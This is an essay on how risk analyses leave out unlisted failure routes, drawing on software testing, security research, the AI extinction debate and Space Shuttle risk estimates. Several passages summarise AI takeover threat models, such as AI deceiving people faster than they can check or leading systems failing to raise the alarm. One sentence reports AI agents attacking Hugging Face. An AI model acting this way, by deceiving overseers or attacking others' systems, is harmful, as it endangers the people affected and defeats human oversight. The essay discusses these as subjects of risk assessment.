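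After a failure, programmers change the code, so their earlier tests were of a different program. The repair may have introduced a new fault, as Honeywell's corrections to Multics did. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair.

Attackers violate the condition because they choose their inputs. A bug that affects one input in a trillion rarely causes harm if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who knows the bug can trigger it on the first try. Karger and Schell saw no random hardware failures in 1,100 hours on Multics, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 370 hours, but that bound does not apply to the processor flaw they noticed during the same tests.

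### Testing by category

Most testers divide the possible inputs into categories that the program should treat alike, then try one or a few from each, rather than drawing inputs at random. This is called partition testing, and it seems like the sensible way to cover a large space. A list of threat scenarios works in much the same way, with each scenario representing a family of similar routes.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared partition testing, which divides inputs into categories and tests each one, with random testing and found surprisingly little difference. They built on an earlier model in which most categories contain few failing inputs and a few contain almost only failing inputs. They varied the number of categories, the share with high failure rates and how high those rates were. In these simulations, random testing was always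 at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure with the same number of tests. In one case from the earlier work, 32 random tests did as well on average as one test in each of 25 categories.

Dividing inputs into categories helps testers less than expected because they rarely know that all the inputs in a category will behave alike. If a category contains both inputs that work and inputs that fail, one passed test shows little about the others. Categories that perfectly separated working inputs from failing ones would reveal every bug, but to create such categories, testers would have to know where the bugs are.

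Partition testing had a clear advantage when some categories were small and likely to contain failures. Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", concentrating tests on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. Their examples include a routine written by the least experienced programmer, one that has failed before, and one that makes its designer uneasy. They also thought partition testing was the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures, since random tests would almost never trigger them.

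Tests that are good at finding bugs are poor evidence that none remain. Once the programmers have repaired the bugs in a suspicious routine, passing the same tests again shows only that those repairs worked. By Hamlet and Taylor's figures, it takes about 4.6 million random tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than one time in a million, while one passed test in each of 100 categories, treated as roughly equivalent to 100 random tests, supports only a claim that the program fails less than about one time in 25.

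These comparisons rest on assumptions about how failures are spread among the inputs, and Hamlet and Taylor say that experiments might prove them wrong. The gap between 100 tests and 4.6 million is much harder to dispute. A list of threat scenarios that starts with the most worrying routes has the same strength and weakness as suspicion testing.

### Estimating what has not shown up yet

A tester can also check how often the program still does something new. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species their rainforest traps have missed. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

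The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. If a sample contains n inputs, and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, then

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁/n

This is because, if the inputs are shuffled, the last one showed something new only if its behaviour appears nowhere else in the sample. The fraction of inputs whose behaviour occurred only once is f₁/n. If a million random inputs have produced 20 such behaviours, the estimate is 20 in a million, or one in 50,000, so the tester should expect to run about 50,000 more inputs before seeing anything new.

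If every failure counts as a new behaviour and none has occurred so far, the next input is no more likely to cause a failure than to show something new. In this example, if a tester has checked all million results, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit on failures of three in a million. The Good-Turing estimate also estimates how much of the program's behaviour the tests have yet to reach. It works without anyone checking whether each output is correct, but it will miss a wrong answer that looks like behaviour already seen.

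In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. In his version, a species is a path through the code, together with whether the program crashed on it. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance of a new path on the next input was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance of a new path had fallen to about one in 1.3 million.

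The time since the last discovery would have been a poor measure of progress. The search had slowed about tenfold between the 12-hour and 24-hour marks, but the time since the last discovery was 18 minutes at the first and 31 seconds at the second, which might suggest that the search was speeding up.

Böhme also used Chao1, a formula from ecology, to estimate how many paths AFL could find in total. The formula estimates the number of missing paths as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice, and adds this to the number already found. By this estimate, AFL had found 78% of the paths after 12 hours and 98% after 24. Although new paths were becoming rare, the second figure was too high. It implies a total of about 5,200 paths, and AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

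Such errors arise partly because a fuzzer does not sample independently. When AFL finds an input that reaches new code, it makes variations of that input, so one discovery can lead to a burst of others. Ten minutes into the same test, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of his other predictions were within one percentage point, and in tests of six programs lasting a total of 8.2 months, the errors shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. Researchers have not settled how far to trust these methods. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed a new way to check how reliably they estimate how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

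The estimate also applies only to inputs the fuzzer can produce. AFL creates inputs by randomly changing sample files, and Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs it can reach this way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly describes the Good-Turing figure as a limit on the chance of generating an input that exposes an error. Real users may send files the fuzzer would never create, and attackers will if it helps them. The fuzzer must also be able to detect the failures it causes. Böhme used a tool that detects memory-handling errors, so the absence of crashes did not show whether the program displayed the right picture.

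### When the search method changes

A search can therefore look finished because the tool has found nearly everything it can find. Suppose a flaw appears only when a file contains one particular 64-bit value. A fuzzer that fills in that value at random will almost never hit it, as with the password on the Multics trap door. The fuzzer could run for years and report a tiny chance of finding anything new. That estimate would be correct for the inputs the fuzzer generates, but a person who reads the code can see the value and write a file that contains it.

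AI systems that read code can search in this second way and cover far more programs than human reviewers have time for. People already find flaws with AI tools, as VulnCheck's count showed. What we can learn about earlier testing from such discoveries depends on the code's history. A flaw in a program written last month may only mean that nobody had looked yet, but if one survived ten years of fuzzing in a widely used program, the fuzzers' low estimates left out at least one route that another method could find.

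A count of the serious flaws AI tools have found in long-tested programs is not enough to estimate how often such programs contain them. A researcher would also need to know how many programs the tools searched without finding one, and how many of the reported flaws the programs' maintainers confirmed. Ten confirmed flaws in 20 well-tested programs would be a reason to distrust clean records in general, while ten in 20,000 would suggest that most clean records were fairly accurate, at least for the kinds of flaw the new tools can find.

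## The case for tying risk analysis to specific mechanisms

A short list of unlikely routes doesn't prove that the total risk is small, because attackers use routes that nobody listed and programs fail on inputs that nobody tried. Someone can accept this and still object when critics go on, as they often do, to treat the unlisted routes as a danger of some definite size and ask governments or companies to pay for protection against it. People who object want critics to first describe a mechanism, meaning how one event leads to the next until the harm occurs.

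### Who asks for a mechanism

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, is one of the best-known people to ask for a mechanism in the debate over AI and human extinction. In June 2023, a week after prominent AI scientists signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, he wrote in a letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. That December, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he wrote that he had spoken with many of the leading people who worry about this risk and still didn't "see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction." He thought most of their arguments came down to "it could happen". He said he couldn't prove that it won't, just as he couldn't prove that our radio waves won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us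 out.

The economist Tyler Cowen asks for a model and evidence, not just a described path to catastrophe. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) links to an interview in which he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He said that there are many such models for COVID and climate change, along with data. One reader built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned with human wishes at first, then much worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. According to that reader, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence.

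In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments have to set priorities but shouldn't base them on these probabilities. They also accept that there are "unknown unknowns" and that concrete evidence may come too late.

People are still asking for specific mechanisms in 2026. When AI researchers publicly warned of extinction in September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked how it could happen and reported two broad paths, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Each could include many different routes, so Ng could still ask for the steps. His recent remarks are more about motives. In an interview summarised in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he said that large AI companies exaggerate the risks to obtain regulation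 that favours them. That may be a reason to distrust the companies' estimates, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits.

### Claims that no observation can refute

The most careful argument for mechanisms comes from computer security, which also supplied much of the case against short lists. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, begins with the familiar point that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because a break-in may not have happened yet.

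Advice of the form "you must do X to be secure" makes X a necessary condition for security. To refute it, someone would have to find a system that is secure without X, but they can only observe that nobody has broken into a system so far, not that nobody ever will. Herley, for example, had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. The password breaks most of the usual rules, but its record doesn't refute any of them.

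By contrast, one successful attack on a system with X refutes a claim that X is sufficient. *Status Report on the First Round*, a review of candidates for a US encryption standard, gives an example. The designers of a cipher called DFC offered proofs that part of it resisted certain attacks under a mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked simplified versions of the cipher with methods outside the model. The proofs were still valid, but the attacks showed that they did not establish the cipher's security.

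Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate. A new attack, or merely the idea of one, can lead people to add a measure to the list, and no observation can show that the measure is unnecessary. People also go from saying "X is enough to stop this attack" to saying "X is necessary", because the same evidence supports both claims and none can refute the second.

Passwords show where this leads. A different random password for every account stops a break-in at one from spreading to the others. If each password contains 40 bits of randomness, a person with 100 accounts has to remember

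100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

where the second term is for remembering which password goes with which account. That is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Experts who call this necessary are demanding something almost nobody can do. They also have no good way to decide which rules to drop. Herley found no organisation that backed its password advice with testable claims or evidence of better outcomes, and he cites a survey in which 231 security experts varied greatly in how important they thought each piece of advice was.

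Even small questions about security are hard to settle. In slides for a talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley recalls a proposal that websites stop hiding passwords behind dots as users type. Schneier agreed in June 2009, but after a week of furious argument online, he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

One approach Herley considers is to define security as meeting a set of goals. A successful attack then shows that the goals were insufficient, but nothing can show that one of them was unnecessary. Another is to prove a system secure, but a proof needs assumptions about what attackers can do, and no observation will reveal that the designer overestimated the attackers.

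A weaker claim is that security measure X improves security, which can be tested by comparing people who use it with people who don't. If the comparison shows no difference, a defender of X can reply that it protects against an attack that hasn't happened yet, or that attackers are using an easier method for now. The attack may also be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, a trial with a million unprotected users would average one victim a year.

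His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which X should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the outcomes are the same, X doesn't help. A condition like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Many researchers never specify the attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims from 12 studies of secret keys derived from biological data. None was fully supported, and one recurring reason was that the attacker wasn't described.

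Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extend the criticism to security research in general, which they think makes little use of practices that other sciences agree on. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being wrong. Saying what would refute a claim also forces its author to make it precise. "No true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge" cannot be refuted, because the speaker can deny that any Scotsman who does so is a true one. They add that the test is not always clear-cut. Popper once called Darwinism untestable and later retracted that view.

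The claim that a dangerous unlisted route exists has the form Herley describes. Finding such a route would confirm it, but no search, however long, could refute it. A single serious new route would refute the opposite claim, that the listed routes make up nearly all the risk. Only the analyst with the list therefore risks being proved wrong, as Popper's standard requires.

Critics can answer that they often claim less than this. Someone who says an analyst hasn't shown the remainder to be small is pointing to a gap in the argument, which anyone can check by reading the analysis. Herley's asymmetry also works against the analyst, because failing to describe a disaster doesn't show that none is possible. Herley says that nobody gets feedback on whether untestable measures work, but doesn't call them worthless.

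So his argument works against critics who claim that the unlisted risk is large, or that some precaution is essential, but can't say what would change their minds. It doesn't work against those who only refuse to accept an upper bound. Critics of the first kind could also make their claim testable. For example, they could predict that a new team, given a month, will find a route that at least doubles the listed total, and accept that their claim is weaker if several good teams fail.

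### Any number will do

Without a mechanism, one person can put the remaining risk at 0.01% and another at 50%, and neither can show the other where the mistake is. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "pseudo-quantification". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside are likely to interpret it like an aircraft failure rate.

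The figure also depends on how people summarise their uncertainty. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest that worked with a range of 7% to 35%, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The average is 2.2% and the middle value is 0.1%, so two people with these same beliefs could report numbers that differ by a factor of 22.

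Describing a mechanism doesn't solve this problem by itself, as Ng's own example shows. He proposed listing the steps to a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. For an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years, he put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at under 1%, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1%:

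0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on the second step. If the leading systems learned from similar data by similar methods, a flaw in one may exist in the others too, just as one flood can disable every generator. Raising that step's probability from 1% to 50% makes the result 1 in 200,000. If instead all three original estimates are ten times too low, the result is 1 in 10,000.

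Nobody has data that would settle which figure is closest. Herley and van Oorschot warn against judging a model by how reasonable its assumptions seem rather than by whether its predictions come true. Ignoring air resistance, for example, works for a falling brick but not for a feather. Judged by successful predictions, the estimate of 1 in 10 million is no better established than the estimate of 10%.

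Readers who disagree with Ng's figure can change the step they doubt and see how much the answer moves, which they can't do with a bare 10%. This is a good reason to make analysts show their working, but it doesn't mean the remainder is small. Leaving the remainder out of the sum sets it to zero, which is also a number chosen without evidence.

The blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of something close to this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He described the fallacy as reasoning that because nobody has any idea how things will go, things will be fine. Aryeh Englander made a similar point to Narayanan and Kapoor in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He asked how they could be confident that restrictive policies are "likely to increase x-risk" if forecasts are so unreliable. He was still happy to support policies that suit a range of risk estimates.

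### Something to act on

Ng's third reason for wanting mechanisms is that listing the steps to a bioweapon attack would help governments "choke off paths to this outcome". He wrote that AI could advise someone who wants to make a bioweapon, much as ChatGPT can advise someone who wants an Olympic medal, but that the laboratory work and spreading the weapon remain very hard. If one step is ordering DNA from a supplier, for example, a government can require suppliers to check their orders, but it can't respond in a similar way to a warning that AI might somehow kill people.

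*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) also argues that the harms existing AI systems cause should come first, because people can reduce them now, while runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate. That order makes sense if the advance is far away, but our inability to anticipate it is no evidence that it is, and there may be little time to prepare once it arrives.

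People can also sometimes prevent a harm they don't understand. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. It was able to because captains could count their sick sailors and see that the juice worked. Other measures require understanding only part of a mechanism. The containment building around a nuclear reactor is meant to hold in radioactive material no matter what sequence of events melted the core, because the material must escape the building to hurt anyone outside.

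Prevention therefore needs either a record of outcomes or at least one step that many routes share. Without either, people can't tell a useful precaution from a useless one, and they start to accumulate the measures Herley describes, which can't be removed. This matters when many precautions compete for the same money. Cowen worries instead that people will give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

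None of this shows how large the risk is. A doctor who can't find the cause of a fever may have no cure, but would be wrong to record that the patient is well. The doctor can still keep the patient under observation, run more tests and put off anything that can't be undone.

### Limits that appear in the details

A vague description of a danger leaves out the obstacles to it, and some of these become apparent only when somebody works through a specific route. Ng thought that killing every human within a century would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable, and that the safeguards around tools such as nuclear weapons would make this very hard even for a future AI. RAND's 2025 report takes a similar approach to several possible routes to extinction.

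In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace looks for such gaps in the usual argument for extinction. One common step is that AI will repeatedly improve AI until it is far beyond human control. Grace replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that a confident prediction of doom needs evidence that this one is fast. She also doubts that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person could quickly invent decisive weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so the machine would have to match a large organisation, which is much harder than outperforming one person.

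A commenter in the discussion of Cowen's challenge illustrates the point about speed with two systems that improve themselves. In the computer game Factorio, miners dig up material that the player uses to make more miners, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, can repeatedly process its own source code to produce a better compiler, but nobody expects this to lead to similar growth. We can tell which system grows explosively only from the details of how each one works.

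Another commenter in the same discussion gives the best answer to this argument. The commenter imagines someone 10 million years ago who had to show, with a model tested against data, that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth would have won any fight. A careful analyst could have identified only real limits and still reached the wrong conclusion, because the decisive step was the invention of weapons. But the example is chosen with hindsight, and most animals alive at the time had no descendants that threatened sloths. It therefore shows that an analysis of known limits can fail badly, but not how often this happens.

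A limit has to apply to most paths to lower the total risk by much. An essay in Noema goes further, arguing that any potential path to extinction from rogue AI has checkpoints that would serve as warning signs. If that is right, people don't have to list the paths. The claim also passes Herley's test, because one plausible path that avoids the checkpoints would refute it. Its defenders have to show that nothing could get around the checkpoints, and that people would notice in time when an AI system passed one.

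Observed incidents can also supply details. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport takes the attack as a good guide to the near future and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." The attack is good evidence that such systems can cause mayhem, but much weaker evidence about worse harms, because people would see a less than catastrophic incident first whether or not a catastrophe was possible later.

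### An argument against every new technology

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning leads to conclusions that nobody accepts. Nobody had listed every way that electricity or the internet might end civilisation, yet few people now think that either should have been held back for that reason. Ng makes the same objection using the example of aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Ng also points to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects past fears about new technologies. The archive is useful evidence of how readily people panic, but a record of predicted extinctions can contain only false alarms, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

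Grace tests the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, it is hard to give them goals that fully match what people want, and they can do far more than any individual. The same reasoning implies that they should take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause real problems, but people don't generally regard these as a threat to human existence.

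Someone could reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace answers that anyone making the argument about AI then has to mention these differences and show that they matter. Despite her objections, she considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern, but can't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Critics who appeal to unlisted routes can fix their argument in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that incompleteness alone can't count against one technology more than another, so these critics have to name a difference between the technologies, such as how much harm a single failure could do or whether an adversary is looking for routes.

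Ng would dispute some of these differences in the case of AI, which he compares to an electric motor that people can put into a blender or a car. A motor never looks for a way around a safeguard. People can investigate whether AI systems do, so they can make progress on this version of the dispute.

### Studying mechanisms and dismissing what lacks one

People who demand mechanisms often conflate the claim that analysts should study mechanisms with the claim that everyone may treat a risk as negligible if nobody has described a mechanism for it. The arguments above give good support to the first claim but do not establish the second. Most security engineers would agree with the first, since their attacks on Multics consisted of working out mechanisms in detail.

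In his statement, Ng calls for risk analysis tied to specific mechanisms, asking the government to pay agencies to draw up "a comprehensive list of risks", work out the steps and estimate the odds. He also draws a conclusion about the size of the risk, calling fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his subtitle. That conclusion follows from "I don't see any plausible path" only if he or the experts he consulted would probably have seen a path if there were one. This is a factual claim about how good people are at finding such paths, and he gives little evidence for it.

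The history of chlorofluorocarbons refutes the rule that risks with no known mechanism are always negligible. Chemists introduced these gases as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1950, someone who worried that they might harm the whole planet could not have named a mechanism. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described one in 1974, when they worked out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. We can't infer from this case how often the rule fails, because plenty of other chemicals with no known mechanism of global harm have never caused any.

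People then argue about who has to prove what. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football": one side assumes that the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, and the other could as easily assume danger until somebody proves safety. Neither default suits every decision, because what counts as negligible depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs $1 and would fully prevent a loss of $1,000, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If the loss is only $10, the probability has to be above 10%. An unlisted risk of 1% is therefore negligible when the loss is $10, but not when it is $1,000.

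This calculation can also be abused, because the threshold falls towards zero as the imagined loss grows, making almost any precaution seem justified. The calculation assumes that the precaution works, which is usually the hardest thing to show when nobody can describe how the harm would happen.

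## How much lists of failures leave out: experiments and engineering records

Short lists of pathways would be good enough for most decisions if they seldom left out much, or if readers allowed for what was missing. Psychologists have tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. Engineers have compared the risks they calculated for rockets and reactors with the accidents that followed.

### Why a car won't start

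In the best-known experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each listed more specific causes, such as headlights left on. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided them among the seven branches.

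The researchers gave two smaller groups trees with three branches missing and warned them in the instructions that the categories shown probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those for professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The table shows the share of failures each group put under "all other problems", followed by two calculated figures for comparison.

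| Participants and missing branches | Full tree | Pruned tree | If they had ignored the gap | If they had fully allowed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the students made almost no allowance for the missing branches. The share nearly doubled, but the answers had to add up to 100, so it would have risen to 12.8% even if the students had treated the missing branches as nonexistent and scaled up the rest. The mechanics went about a third of the way from ignoring the missing branches to allowing for them fully, and still put the remainder at about half of what it should have been. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems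 harsh, since they did much better than the students with the same pruned tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

"Should" here means consistent with the answers of people who saw the full tree. The comparison doesn't use records of real breakdowns.

A second study had the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. This last finding is closer to the problem of total risk. An official who reads a report with three scenarios may estimate a lower total risk than one who reads about six, even if both know their lists are incomplete.

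The students presumably knew that cars have starter motors but forgot about them because the tree left them out. The experiment therefore measures how badly people recall familiar causes that a list omits, and it can't show how much they would allow for causes that nobody has discovered.

### Why readers overlook the gap

Readers might have a good reason for assigning few failures to "all other problems". If they trust whoever drew the tree to have included every important cause, they should expect few others. They might also count the missing causes under other branches. A reader who finds no ignition branch could treat a loose wire as a battery problem without having forgotten that wires come loose.

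Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations against a third, availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and which branches they assigned those causes to. Trust in the tree explained none of the effect. Availability was a widespread cause, and ambiguous branches also contributed. The low figures therefore look more like a mistake than a sensible inference from an expert's list.

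*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than novices, but still didn't fully allow for the missing branches.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in 1994, called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

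s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, naming them tends to bring more evidence to mind, so

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

"All other problems" covers many cases in a single description, so it gets less support than those cases would get if the tree named them. The first group of students shows how large the difference can be. On the full tree, the battery, fuel and engine branches received 53.3% between them, and the other causes received 46.8%. On the pruned tree, "all other problems" covered those other causes and received 14%. If support for the three named branches stayed at 53.3, that 14% corresponds to support of only 8.7, compared with 46.8 on the full tree.

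The theory also accounts for another result from Fischhoff and colleagues, who found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. If splitting tends to raise an estimate, students who saw the full tree may have given too much weight to the branches it named, and a tree with 20 branches would probably have changed their answers again. The experiment shows that the format affects people's estimates, but not which format leads to the right answer.

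### When detail pushes the estimate up

People sometimes rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario was only one of the ways a break could happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

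Publicity can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues recall that leading recombinant DNA researchers warned the public about hypothetical risks from new organisms and soon regretted it. According to one account they quote, the scariest scenarios got the widest publicity. Slovic and colleagues also asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. The estimates for homicide were nearly four times those for diabetes, but diabetes killed about twice as many people. Two newspapers they examined ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together.

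This is a reason to be cautious when critics illustrate the unlisted risk with one frightening story. Their audience may overrate that story and still underrate all the routes that neither the critic nor the analyst has mentioned.

A long list can also inflate the estimate of total risk. Someone reluctant to put any route below 1% will arrive at a total of 63% for 100 independent routes, even if most of those routes really have a one-in-a-million chance.

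### Multiplying obstacles

Breaking a single route into a chain of obstacles usually has the opposite effect. The probability that an attacker gets past two obstacles, A and B, is

P(past A and past B) = P(past A) × P(past B, given past A)

The correct figure is the chance that an attacker who has already got past A also gets past B. Using the chance for an average attacker is a mistake, because those who get past A are rarely average.

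Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers complete each step 10% of the time on average. Multiplying the five chances gives one success in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose 1% of the attackers are experts who complete any step 90% of the time, while the others manage about 9%. The average for each step is still 10%, but an attacker picked at random now completes all five about one time in 170, which is nearly 600 times the first figure. Almost all the successes come from the experts.

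Dependence between obstacles can also make a theft look too likely when the separate probabilities are multiplied. For example, a thief who spends everything on bribing the first guard has nothing left for the second. But skill, money and inside help make most obstacles easier at once, so an analyst who multiplies without checking for such common factors is more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it.

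Which error dominates depends on how people arrive at the estimate. If they hear only one vivid story, they will probably overrate its likelihood. If they give every item on a long list a minimum probability and combine them, they will overrate the total. A report that covers a few routes and breaks each into many obstacles can make the risk look too small in both ways, because readers forget the other routes and careless multiplication understates the listed ones. The multiplication error can be larger. Participants in the car experiment put the remainder at roughly a third to a half of its proper size, whereas multiplying the probabilities of dependent steps as if they were independent can give a result that is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

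### The Space Shuttle

To learn how much professional analysts leave out, people need to look at systems that have run long enough to have accidents, because experiments like these can't show it. NASA's Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, when hot gas burned through the seals in a booster rocket joint. Columbia broke up on its way home in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

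Before the Challenger accident, estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle on a given flight differed by a factor of about a thousand. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

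IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces these figures to the safety reviews for Galileo, a probe to Jupiter that carried plutonium. The first contractor found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at a rate between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that this record included motors too old to be a fair guide. It assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A second contractor went back to the record in 1983 and estimated about 1 in 100. Two years later, NASA's Johnson Space Center assigned a probability level corresponding to 1 in 100,000 to a fracture in a booster's case or joints, much like the failure that destroyed Challenger.

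NASA's list therefore included the route that destroyed Challenger, but with far too low a probability. The accident is good evidence against trusting the probabilities on a list, but poor evidence that lists leave out important routes. The most accurate estimates came from people who looked at how often similar rockets had failed for any reason.

NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights using 30 years of experience. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing the newspaper Florida Today, reports that the chance of a catastrophic accident was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those rates, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. The figures may be somewhat too high, although one run of successful flights can't rule them out. The managers'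 figure fits the record much less well, because it implies that a loss within the first 25 flights had a chance of only about 1 in 4,000.

*Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA's account of a retrospective calculation of the shuttle's risk, reports that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of that risk. Successful flights had taught NASA little about these sources, and the risk dropped significantly only after the accidents revealed them.

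Once analysts knew about both accidents, their model roughly matched the record. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight. The actual rate was two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. They were pleased with the agreement, but it is weak evidence of how complete the model would have been without knowledge of the accidents.

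Their results are more useful for showing how much risk a short list would miss even when analysts know the other scenarios. Nearly 200 people contributed to NASA's model. Its three most likely scenarios made up 54% of the calculated risk, and its top ten made up 74%. A team that examined only the top three, even with perfect accuracy, would have missed almost half the risk that NASA could calculate.

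### NASA's margins for unknown risks

In the NASA-funded study *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to find out how far calculated risks usually fall short of actual risks. They included both routes that analysts had never thought of and routes that analysts knew about but rated too low, so their subject is broader than the remainder. They put both Shuttle accidents in the second category, since engineers knew beforehand that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle.

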